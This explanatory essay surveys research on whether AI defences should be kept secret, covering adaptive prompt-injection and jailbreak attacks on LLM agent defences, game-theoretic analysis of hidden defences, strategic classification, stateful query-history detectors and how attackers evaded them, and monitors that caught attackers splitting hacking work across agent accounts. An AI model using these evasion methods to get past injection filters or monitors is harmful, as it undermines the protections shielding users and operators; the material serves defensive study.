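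Defences for image classifiers have not improved much since then. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still partly withstands adaptive attacks, but is hard to apply to large models, protects only against the kinds of change used in training, and makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Some other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only changes so small that a person would not notice even larger ones.

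### "The Attacker Moves Second"

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences against fixed lists of jailbreaks and prompt injections that had worked on older models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

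| Approach | Defences | How they are meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request, or add a protective instruction | Above 95% for all three |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag attacks | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
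| Secret tests | Data Sentinel, MELON | Check the model's behaviour with a prompt the attacker doesn't know | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The team used four families of attack. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the best inputs to write new ones.

- Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to choose which words to change.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model receives a reward for successful inputs, and its own parameters change so that it produces more of them.
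- In a search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work rather than trying every family. They assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, so their results show that someone can break these defences, but not how much effort a typical criminal would need. The rates in different rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers mostly followed each defence's original tests.

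Several defences were hardly better than none. The search attack succeeded in 100 percent of test cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence and in 99 percent with Spotlighting. PIGuard reduced the success rate to 71 percent, the lowest among the filters, but the agent then completed only 39 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 74 percent.

As a group, human attackers did better than the automated search. Across 29 scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans because it uses the best result from up to several hundred people but only a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

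The contest's organisers did not tell participants that some of the agents had defences, but participants still beat every challenge. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, so the defences were not very secret. Someone attacking a real product usually can't see this much.

### What secrecy was worth to MELON

Nasr's team directly measured the value of secrecy for one defence, MELON, which protects agents against prompt injection by running the model twice. The first run is normal, and the second replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats the material as containing a hidden instruction.

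This defence works as long as an injection has the same effect in both runs. An attacker who knows about the second run can write an injection that takes effect only when the agent is doing the user's real task, though an attacker who doesn't know about it can also write one by accident.

| Attack on an agent using Llama 3.3 70B | Test cases in which the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 100% |
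| MELON, attacker ignorant of it | 76% |
| MELON, attacker with full knowledge of it | 95% |

Knowing the design therefore raised the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, or about 15 of the 80 test cases. MELON prevented attacks in 24 percent of cases while its design was secret and in only 5 percent once the attacker knew it, so secrecy accounted for about four-fifths of its protection. But MELON was a poor defence even while its design was secret, because the attacker still succeeded about three times out of four.

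One case can't establish what secrecy is worth in general. MELON depends on a hidden prompt, so it probably loses more from disclosure than a defence that contains no secret. But the undefended agent failed every time, so knowing the design could have added at most 24 points to the attack's success rate here. That knowledge could add much more against a defence that stops nearly all attackers who don't know its design.

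The result also depends on how many attempts the attacker has. The ignorant attacker could send up to 800 queries to the defended agent and improve his injections based on its responses, so he didn't need to know why an attempt had failed. With only a few attempts, he might have done much worse than an informed attacker. The researchers report only one such comparison, on one model, and note that results vary a good deal between runs of the search.

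### Other tests with informed attackers

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, independently tested eight defences against prompt injection. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of each defence and white-box access to the agent. Every defence failed more than half the time. To get past a detector, they optimised the attack text so that the agent would obey it and the detector would not flag it. One detector had flagged 61 percent of the original attacks, but only 1 percent of the adapted ones on one agent and 10 percent on the other.

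This was a small study, with 100 test cases and two agents built on small open-weight models. It doesn't show how much the attackers gained from knowing the defence. On one agent, the original attacks succeeded only 9 percent of the time with no defence, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defence. Much of that improvement must have come from using the model's gradients. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also retested MELON, Data Sentinel and five other defences, and concluded that static tests overestimate how well such defences work.

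In a study of pop-ups, Zhang and colleagues compared attackers who used fixed pages and knew nothing about the defence with attackers who knew how it worked and could revise each page up to ten times. For agents that receive a list of the page's buttons and links as well as a screenshot, the attackers' success rate against a detector called SnapGuard rose from 15.9 percent in the first case to 80.6 percent in the second. SnapGuard had caught most of the fixed pages because their plain borders made the screenshots look unusually simple. The borders were an incidental part of the layout, and an informed attacker could change them without making the page any less malicious.

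This increase is much larger than the one for MELON, but it doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone, because the informed attackers also had more attempts. Secrecy made little difference for most of the other defences, because attackers with fixed pages already succeeded at least 87 percent of the time.

### Defences that limit what an agent may do

The defences that have held up best against adaptive attacks assume that an attacker may fool the model, so they restrict what the model can do instead of trying to recognise malicious text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to security principles from the 1970s, including least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs.

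Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise his unread emails. An ordinary program outside the model checks every action against a set of rules, which for this task allow the agent to read emails but not to send any. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the others to an attacker. The model may be fooled and try to forward them, but the program blocks the action. An attacker who has read the rules still can't get the emails sent, because knowing the rules doesn't let him change them.

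Progent, one such defence, restricts which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and it plans the agent's steps before the agent reads any untrusted material. Nasr's team did not test CaMeL or similar designs because the team's attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

Narisetty's team tested Progent with an attacker who knew how it worked. In Progent, a language model writes the rules and updates them during a task. The attacker targeted this model by disguising a malicious action as a routine, already approved step.

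| Condition | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because disguising the instruction also made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. The result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The team tried only one handwritten attack, on a small model. Its members also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. But Progent's designers reported similar success rates, between 0.5 and 4.2 percent, for their own adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo*, where the attacker adapts without knowing the defence, the success rate against Progent on a small OpenAI model was 7.7 percent.

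Two other results from 2026 favour limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. *Composable Trust for Language Models* combines a proved limit on what untrusted text can authorise with a defence that only makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions. Under attacks built to break the system, the share of injections it stopped fell from 94 to 87 percent, but none of 12 attempts to authorise an action succeeded. Twelve attempts would be weak evidence on their own, but here they check a limit that has also been proved.

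*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences for secrets that developers had placed in a model's prompt. The attacker was an AI agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds based on the replies. It eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but in 15,000 attempts it never got a secret past ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivery.

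Such limits make agents less useful, though estimates of how much vary widely. In Narisetty's test, Progent reduced the share of completed tasks by about 18 percentage points and required roughly 15 times as many calls to the language model. In *AutoDojo*, which used more capable models, the reduction was at most 7 points when there was no attack. CaMeL offered the best protection of the ten defences in *AutoDojo*, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

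Some tasks require trusting outside material. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the file has to determine who receives the money. A rule against taking the recipient from untrusted text stops an attacker from inserting his own account number, but it also stops the agent from paying the bill. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but users who receive many such requests may stop reading them.

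Restricting actions also doesn't prevent an agent from giving its user a false summary of a document that an attacker has altered. And an attacker who knows the rules can look for ways to do harm using only allowed actions. Narisetty and colleagues did not test such an attack and regard it as the obvious next experiment. Secrecy could therefore still help a little, because an attacker who doesn't know which actions are allowed has to find out by trying them.

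### Testing a defence and using one

A designer who tests a defence should assume that attackers know all about it. Nobody can predict how much future attackers will know, and a success rate measured against attackers who don't know the design may become worthless if it leaks. Nasr's team recommends giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. A defence that fails such a test can still be useful. The same team considers filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

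A company can keep the details of its filters secret and still choose them by testing them against attackers who know how they work. Governments do something similar when they keep ciphers for classified information secret, even though those ciphers may be as strong as public ones.

Secrecy can make attackers spend more time and send more queries, even if they eventually succeed. In one challenge of the human contest, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, but only 0.4 percent did when MELON was running. At those rates, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average without MELON and 250 with it, which would give a company many more chances to notice the attack. It isn't clear how much of the difference was due to secrecy, since the contest had no comparison group of informed participants. The rates also depend on who took part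 and how hard they tried. With some other defences, a larger share of submissions succeeded than with no defence.

Secrecy is a reasonable extra precaution for a company that would still accept the risk if attackers learned the design. A company using MELON with Llama 3.3 would have to decide whether it could tolerate attacks succeeding 95 percent of the time, even if it hoped secrecy would keep the rate at 76 percent.

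## What game theory says about revealing or hiding a defence

Keeping MELON secret made a difference of 19 percentage points against one search algorithm that had no information about the defence. A cleverer attacker might have guessed that a defence like MELON was running. Game theorists avoid this dependence on one attacker's behaviour by working out the value of secrecy when both sides choose as well as they can.

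In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A pure strategy is a single choice, such as always using the same model, while a mixed strategy picks at random with fixed probabilities. In simultaneous play, neither player knows the other's choice, and in sequential play the second player sees what the first has done. A company that hides its defence is playing simultaneously with its attackers. If it reveals the defence, it moves first in a sequential game.

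### Defended and undefended surrogates

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum use this difference to measure how much a defender loses through a very small disclosure, whether an image classifier has any defence against adversarial examples. The attacker can't query the classifier and has one attempt at a transfer attack, so he must choose whether to build it on a defended or an undefended surrogate.

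The researchers tried nine attacks on 181 public models. Some classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and the others classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Attacks generally worked best when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended, presumably because models trained in similar ways make similar mistakes. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on undefended surrogates made undefended targets misclassify 77 percent of pictures on average, but defended targets only 15 percent. With a typical defended surrogate, the figures were 27 percent for undefended targets and 21 percent for defended ones.

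On ImageNet, the two weakest of the nine attacks didn't follow this pattern. How well the surrogate was defended made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need a particularly well-defended model. Any of the dozens of defended models that researchers have published might work.

### The value of a hidden choice

Under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, the target misclassified the following percentages of ImageNet pictures. These figures include the pictures that models get wrong without any attack, which are 24 percent for undefended models and 28 percent for defended models.

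| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The attacker chooses the row and wants a high number. The company chooses the column and wants a low one. Suppose the company secretly uses an undefended model with probability q. The attacker can then expect

- 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q with an undefended surrogate
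- 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q with a defended surrogate.

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher number. The company therefore does best where the two are equal, at q = 6.40 / 29.72, or 21.53 percent. Both surrogates then give the attacker 36.07. He must also mix, using an undefended surrogate 5.28 percent of the time, because otherwise the company could gain by changing q. These two mixed strategies are an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

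If the company has to reveal its choice, the attacker will match the attack to it. An undefended model would then misclassify 58.16 percent of the pictures and a defended one 36.41 percent, so the company chooses the defended model. Its error rate is 0.34 percentage points higher than the 36.07 percent it would have if it hid its choice, a difference of about 17 of the 5,000 pictures in the test.

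Fenaux and colleagues repeated this calculation for all nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Revealing the defence hurt the company in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. One of those seven was VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, where the defended model did better whichever surrogate the attacker used, so the attacker could work out without being told that a sensible company would use it. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, revealing the defence made no difference on CIFAR-10 and hurt the company by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

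Knowing which kind of surrogate to use had a much larger effect. The best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the normal error of defended CIFAR-10 models, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. Earlier studies underestimated the danger because they used only undefended surrogates. Attackers can learn from a research paper that defended surrogates work better, whatever the company says about its own model.

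Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. That is true of these games, but secrecy helps the company very little if the attacker reasons well. Most of the possible benefit of this kind of secrecy depends on the attacker making a mistake. For example, if the company always uses a defended model and the attacker wrongly picks an undefended surrogate, the ImageNet figure is 30.01 instead of 36.41, a gain of 6.4 points for the company. The researchers expect that secrecy would help more if a company could choose among several very different defences, but they didn't test this.

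### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

This result fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, though it may seem to contradict it. In the paper's sequential game, the company can commit only to a pure strategy, so being transparent means revealing which kind of model it is using. It could instead announce that it uses an undefended model for 21.53 percent of pictures, chosen at random, and keep each draw secret. An attacker who believed the announcement would still get 36.07 with either surrogate. The company can therefore publish its whole policy without doing worse, as long as it keeps the draws secret, as it would a cryptographic key.

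John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this works in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many pure strategies. If p is the attacker's probability of using an undefended surrogate and V(p, q) is the expected percentage of misclassified pictures, his minimax theorem states that

max over p of [min over q of V(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of V(p, q)].

With pure strategies, the payoff can depend on which side reveals its choice first. In the ImageNet example, the attacker would get 34.84 if he had to reveal his surrogate first, and 36.41 if the company had to reveal its model first. When both can randomise and hide their draws, he gets 36.07 whichever side announces its probabilities first.

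*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between revealing a random strategy and revealing the option it picks. Announcing that you will play rock is a bad idea, but announcing that you will play each option a third of the time does no harm. Picking an option at random and then announcing it is no better than announcing rock, because the opponent still knows what you will play.

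A similar result holds for many "security games", in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker picks a target. These games need not be zero-sum, because the two sides may value the targets differently. Conitzer describes a proof that the defender's best mix against an attacker who has observed the probabilities is also an equilibrium strategy against one who hasn't. The proof requires that guards who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) points out that the defender then doesn't need to know whether the attacker has been watching.

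In the ImageNet example, though, the draw is a very weak key, because it has only two possible outcomes and an attacker who always guesses "defended" will be right 78 percent of the time. Keeping the draw secret prevents an extra loss to the company of only 0.34 points.

### Randomised defences in practice

Researchers have also tried to build better classifiers by randomising. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved that no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering a picture. The attacker moves pictures just across the boundary between two labels. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where they land, but this creates a new boundary for the attacker to cross, and the cycle repeats. They also proved that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the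 worst case. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed that when both sides randomise, the game always has at least an approximate equilibrium.

These theorems don't provide a way to find a good mixture. Pinot and colleagues trained one that classified 55 percent of altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 42 percent for ordinary adversarial training. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this gain came from a weak test, in which the attack followed the average gradient of the classifiers in the mixture. If two classifiers have different weaknesses, a change in the average direction may fool neither, although a change aimed at one of them would succeed whenever the system picked it. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack deals with the classifiers one at a time, and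 the mixture did worse against it than a single model with adversarial training.

The principle still held, although that particular defence had failed. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later showed when such mixtures of classifiers help and proposed a new way to train them.

Another problem is that the games above give the attacker a single attempt. Suppose the company in the ImageNet example makes a new draw for every query, and the attacker has a picture that fools its undefended models but not its defended ones. The picture gets through 21.53 percent of the time, so if he sends it ten times, the probability that it gets through at least once is 91 percent. The company could always send the same picture to the same model, but the attacker might then get a new draw by changing one pixel.

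In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They took three randomised defences and fixed the random numbers in advance. In white-box tests, two remained about as robust as before. The third, DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it, fell from 88 to 67 percent accuracy under attack. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns brought it back to 83 percent. They conclude that most of the protection comes from other parts of these defences and recommend avoiding randomness where possible. The drop for DiffPure suggests that randomness can still be useful when attempts are expensive or likely to be noticed.

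### What the players have to know

To calculate the best mix, a company needs to know the numbers in the table, and these depend on the attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues criticise most game models in the field for assuming that each side knows the other's aims and options. This assumption is doubtful in security, where both sides try to hide this information. They propose that defenders instead assign probabilities to the attacker's aims and knowledge.

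The ImageNet results show how much a wrong assumption can cost. A company that expects VNI-FGSM will use an undefended model 21.53 percent of the time. Suppose the attacker uses OPS instead, another of the nine attacks, with an undefended surrogate. OPS makes undefended models misclassify 67.96 percent of pictures and defended ones 32.01 percent, so the company can expect an error of

0.2153 × 67.96 + 0.7847 × 32.01 = 39.75 percent.

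If the company had always used a defended model, none of the nine attacks in the example would have pushed its error above 36.41 percent. It lost 3.34 points by trying to gain 0.34. It could allow for all nine attacks by using an undefended model only 11.73 percent of the time, but that would gain 0.18 points and give no guarantee against any other attack. For most companies, always using a defended model and saying so would be reasonable here.

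### When hiding a rule hurts its owner

Banks, universities and employers also use classifiers that people try to influence. A loan applicant may open or close credit cards to improve his credit score, and a student may take easier classes to raise her average. Strategic classification is the study of how to make good decisions about people who adapt to the decision rule. In this setting, keeping the rule secret can make the classifier owner's decisions worse.

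Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a bank that uses a rule f. If the rule is secret, applicants respond to their own estimate of it, f̂, which they get from the experience of friends or from advice online. Let err(f, g) be the probability that the bank's rule f misjudges an applicant who has adapted to the rule g. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

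If the price is positive, the bank makes more mistakes by hiding its rule than it would by publishing it.

Suppose credit scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and applicants with a score of at least 0 will repay. Every applicant can raise their score by up to 2 points without becoming more likely to repay, and thinks a loan is worth the effort. The bank expects this and sets the threshold at 2. If it publishes the threshold, everyone between 0 and 2 raises their score to 2 and gets a loan. Everyone below 0 gives up because they can't reach 2, so the bank lends to exactly the applicants who will repay.

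Now suppose the bank keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 1.9. Reliable applicants with scores below 1.9 raise them to exactly 1.9, and the bank refuses them. Those with scores between 1.9 and 2 think they already qualify and do nothing, so the bank refuses them too. The bank wrongly turns away 48 percent of all applicants, although the true and estimated thresholds give different decisions for only 0.6 percent of the original scores.

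Ghalme and colleagues define the enlargement set as the people who would get a loan under the published rule but don't get one under the secret rule. This set can be much larger than the set of people on whom the actual rule and the estimate of it disagree, because people who adapt to a threshold stop just past it, where a small error in the estimate matters. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive if the enlargement set contains more than twice as many people as the bank would misjudge with a published rule.

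The direction of the error matters a great deal in this example. If applicants believed the threshold was 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 would wrongly give up, about 4 percent of all applicants. A cautious applicant who aimed slightly too high would avoid most of the harm. Real people may well leave such a margin when unsure, which would reduce the price of opacity.

The researchers also simulated the problem with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Simulated applicants learned the rule from the outcomes of other requests and then adjusted six features, such as the size of the loan and their use of bank cards. Secrecy increased the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few examples, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the site's social network tended to be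 at a disadvantage. One would have got a loan with her original details, but she changed them because most of the people she knew had been refused, and she was then refused too.

The data didn't show how real applicants would have changed their details, and the "correct" decisions came from Prosper's own risk grades rather than from records of who repaid. The 4 and 9 points therefore suggest that the effect can be substantial, but they are weaker evidence of its size at a real bank.

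The bank's mistake was to choose a rule that works well if applicants know it, and then to hide it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank that knew exactly how applicants would respond to a secret rule could learn a suitable one. But the bank usually doesn't know this, because it can't see what applicants believe about the rule, so hiding the rule makes their behaviour harder to predict.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar conclusion about rules that change over time. In their model, applicants can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as students may know a university's past admission cutoffs. The applicants respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it, with γ between 0 and 1. In the worst cases, hiding the current rule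 multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. In other bad cases, the factor is the largest number of kinds of applicant that can all make themselves look the same.

These are worst-case results, and the extra mistakes happen while the institution is still learning and changing its rule. If it started with the right rule and never changed it, applicants' estimates would be correct and secrecy would do no harm.

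### Why a borrower is not an attacker

A bank and a reliable borrower both gain from a loan, so their game is not zero-sum. The bank wants reliable borrowers to understand its lending rule well enough to meet it. In non-zero-sum games, announcing a strategy can benefit the player who announces it. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player gets 1 if both players choose simultaneously, 2 if she can commit to a pure strategy in advance, and up to 2.5 if she can commit to a mixed one.

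An attacker who alters a picture to get it past a filter wants the outcome the filter's owner is trying to prevent, so the owner loses nothing if the attacker misunderstands the defence and fails. The price of opacity was positive for the bank, by contrast, because many of the people confused by secrecy were people it wanted to accept.

In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) study decisions based on a single score, where a false positive is an unqualified person who is accepted and a false negative is a qualified person who is refused. They prove that revealing the whole rule minimises false negatives, and that revealing nothing never produces more false positives than revealing the whole rule. They assume that applicants start with some probabilities for the possible thresholds, including the one actually used, and that this threshold is at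 least as strict as the real standard for being qualified.

A company therefore has a reason to keep its defence secret if it worries only about letting attackers in, and a reason to be open if it worries about turning away good customers. Both concerns apply to many security systems. A spam filter, for example, also judges newsletters that people have asked for, and the senders need to know what would get a newsletter blocked.

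### Revealing part of a rule

A compromise is to reveal enough for qualified people to succeed but not enough for unqualified people to do so. Cohen and colleagues study a decision-maker who can truthfully say that its decision rule is one of several possibilities, without saying which. For example, a company might tell job candidates that the interview will cover lists and binary trees without giving them the questions.

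Suppose that people with a score of at least 1 are qualified, but that the employer has set the threshold at 1.5 because it expects candidates to inflate their scores. Raising a score by one point costs a candidate as much as the job is worth. Candidates initially believe that the threshold could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5, with equal probability. A formula from the paper then gives these outcomes:

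| What the employer says | Who raises their score | Who is misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 1.5 | Candidates between 0.5 and 1.5 | Accepts unqualified candidates between 0.5 and 1 |
| The threshold is between 1.2 and 2 | Candidates between 1 and 2 | Nobody |
| Nothing | Nobody | Refuses qualified candidates between 1 and 1.5 |

With the partial announcement, candidates who make an effort raise their scores to 2, to be certain of passing. This is worthwhile only for those who start above 1, and these are exactly the qualified candidates. If the employer says nothing, the possible thresholds are so spread out that extra effort would raise a candidate's chance of passing too little to be worthwhile, so nobody tries.

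The employer could get the same result by publishing a threshold of 2. Vagueness helps only because the threshold is fixed at 1.5. But a stricter published rule isn't always available. In one of the paper's examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people need 1.9 to be qualified, and the threshold is already at the maximum of 2. If everyone knows the threshold, everyone above 1 can reach it, and the decision-maker is right only 55 percent of the time.

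Suppose instead that candidates think there is a 90 percent chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10 percent chance that it is 2. Most of those who try stop at 1.8 and fail, because going on to 2 would add only 10 percentage points to their chances, which isn't worth the effort. Candidates who start above 1.9 can gain the same 10 percentage points by moving less than 0.1, so they go to 2 and pass. The decision-maker is right every time. Its best announcement is that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, which candidates already believed, so saying nothing would work equally well.

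Both examples require the decision-maker to know what candidates believe. Even with that knowledge, Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement is NP-hard in general, although they give a fast method for cases where candidates consider all the possible rules equally likely. The effect may also wear off, because once candidates who stopped at 1.8 tell others they failed, the next group will aim for 2.

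Partial release is less useful against an attacker in a zero-sum game. If the attacker already has accurate probabilities for the defences a company might be using, a truthful hint can't reduce his average success, because he could ignore it.

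## What each side can keep secret from the other

Hiding a random draw gave the company in the ImageNet example little protection, because the draw was easy to guess. A good cipher key is small, hard to guess and easy to replace, and using it doesn't reveal it. Few secrets in machine learning have all four properties.

Amit, Matherly and colleagues note in *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) that attackers also have secrets, such as their goals, timing and planned steps. The operator of an online model has a record of everyone's queries.

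### Searching the query history

An attacker without a model's parameters often finds an adversarial example by sending thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Each query looks harmless, but ordinary users rarely send so many near-copies. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this difference:

1. A small neural network converts each incoming picture into 256 numbers. Pictures that look alike get similar numbers, even if the attacker has rotated or brightened one of them.
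2. The detector finds the 50 most similar pictures that the same user has already sent, and calculates their average distance from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack.
4. The operator closes the account, and the detector clears its record of that user's queries.

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pictures. One standard attack then needed about 14,700 queries to produce an adversarial example and triggered 288 detections. Another needed about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures before it can raise an alarm. The attacks still succeeded, but an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts for a single picture.

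*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) counters attackers who can open that many accounts by comparing each picture with those of all users. Comparing whole pictures would take too long, about 23 minutes for one ImageNet picture and a million stored ones, so Blacklight reduces each picture to a fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values, divides them into short overlapping sequences, and applies a one-way hash function, which turns each sequence into a number that nobody can practically convert back. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint. Near-copies share most of these numbers, so Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. When the operator rejected every flagged query, none of the five attacks tested succeeded.

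The hash function also uses a "salt", a random value that only the operator knows and can change every day. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't calculate the fingerprints of his own pictures, which makes the salt more like a cipher key than almost anything else in this field.

Attackers turned out not to need the secret salt. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, pointed out that an attacker learns from each rejection that his query was too similar to an earlier one. From enough rejections, he can infer how different his queries have to be, even if he doesn't know which defence is running. Attacks that used this information raised the success rate from close to 0 to almost 100 percent on four defences, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector.

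An operator can reveal less by reacting late. Chen and colleagues suggest banning a user a random number of queries after the detection, so that he can't tell which query triggered it, but he keeps getting answers in the meantime. Making the similarity rule stricter also has a drawback, because it can cause more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper bounds on the share of attacks that such detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

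### From pictures to conversations

Query histories are harder to use for text, because an attacker can reword a request freely and many honest users ask similar questions. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) write in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that the classifiers protecting today's language models mostly judge each request or conversation on its own. They tested the effect of adding a history, using a system that groups all users' queries by meaning. Once a group has five queries, a second language model reads a sample of them and decides whether the group looks like an attack.

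Against an ordinary classifier, an automated attack that learned only whether each query was blocked found a jailbreak for 77 percent of forbidden requests. When the defence used the history of queries, the same attack found none, and another attack's success rate fell from 80 to 9 percent. But attackers who adapted to the new defence succeeded at least 89 percent of the time, even without knowing its exact settings. Using the history also raised the share of harmless queries blocked from 0.35 to 3.5 percent, which few companies would accept. Sabolić and colleagues built the defence from general-purpose models, and a company with a specially trained classifier might stop more attacks and block fewer harmless queries.

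Histories can also expose an attacker who divides a harmful job among several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had one model split hacking exercises into tasks that looked like routine engineering and give them to agents in separate accounts. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack a fifth as often as earlier attacks. A monitor that groups similar activity across accounts detected it about 30 percent sooner and added almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic.

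This advantage shrank when the researchers mixed the attack with much more harmless traffic, which is a concern for the largest providers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes the same difficulty in detecting people who copy models, because their queries may be only a small fraction of the traffic a monitor examines at once. However, the grouping monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Testers who knew exactly how it worked attacked it for two months and kept reusing variants of the same attack in different accounts.

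### What only the operator can see

Criminals and spies already hide attacks by splitting them up. In a 2025 case that Brown and colleagues recount, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. A separate program divided the operation into small requests that looked like defensive work, such as mapping a system or checking whether some passwords were valid. Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions, any one of which might have looked harmless on its own.

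Only Anthropic had the records to connect the many accounts involved in the distillation campaigns against Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI has told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers systematically.

Developers publish some of what they find. A report by Anthropic (2025) describes a chatbot for romance scams and an online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from influence campaigns to biological misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators start from automated detection, public information or tips from partners, then work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. An operator can therefore sometimes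 learn an attacker's aim, which is seldom clear from a single input.

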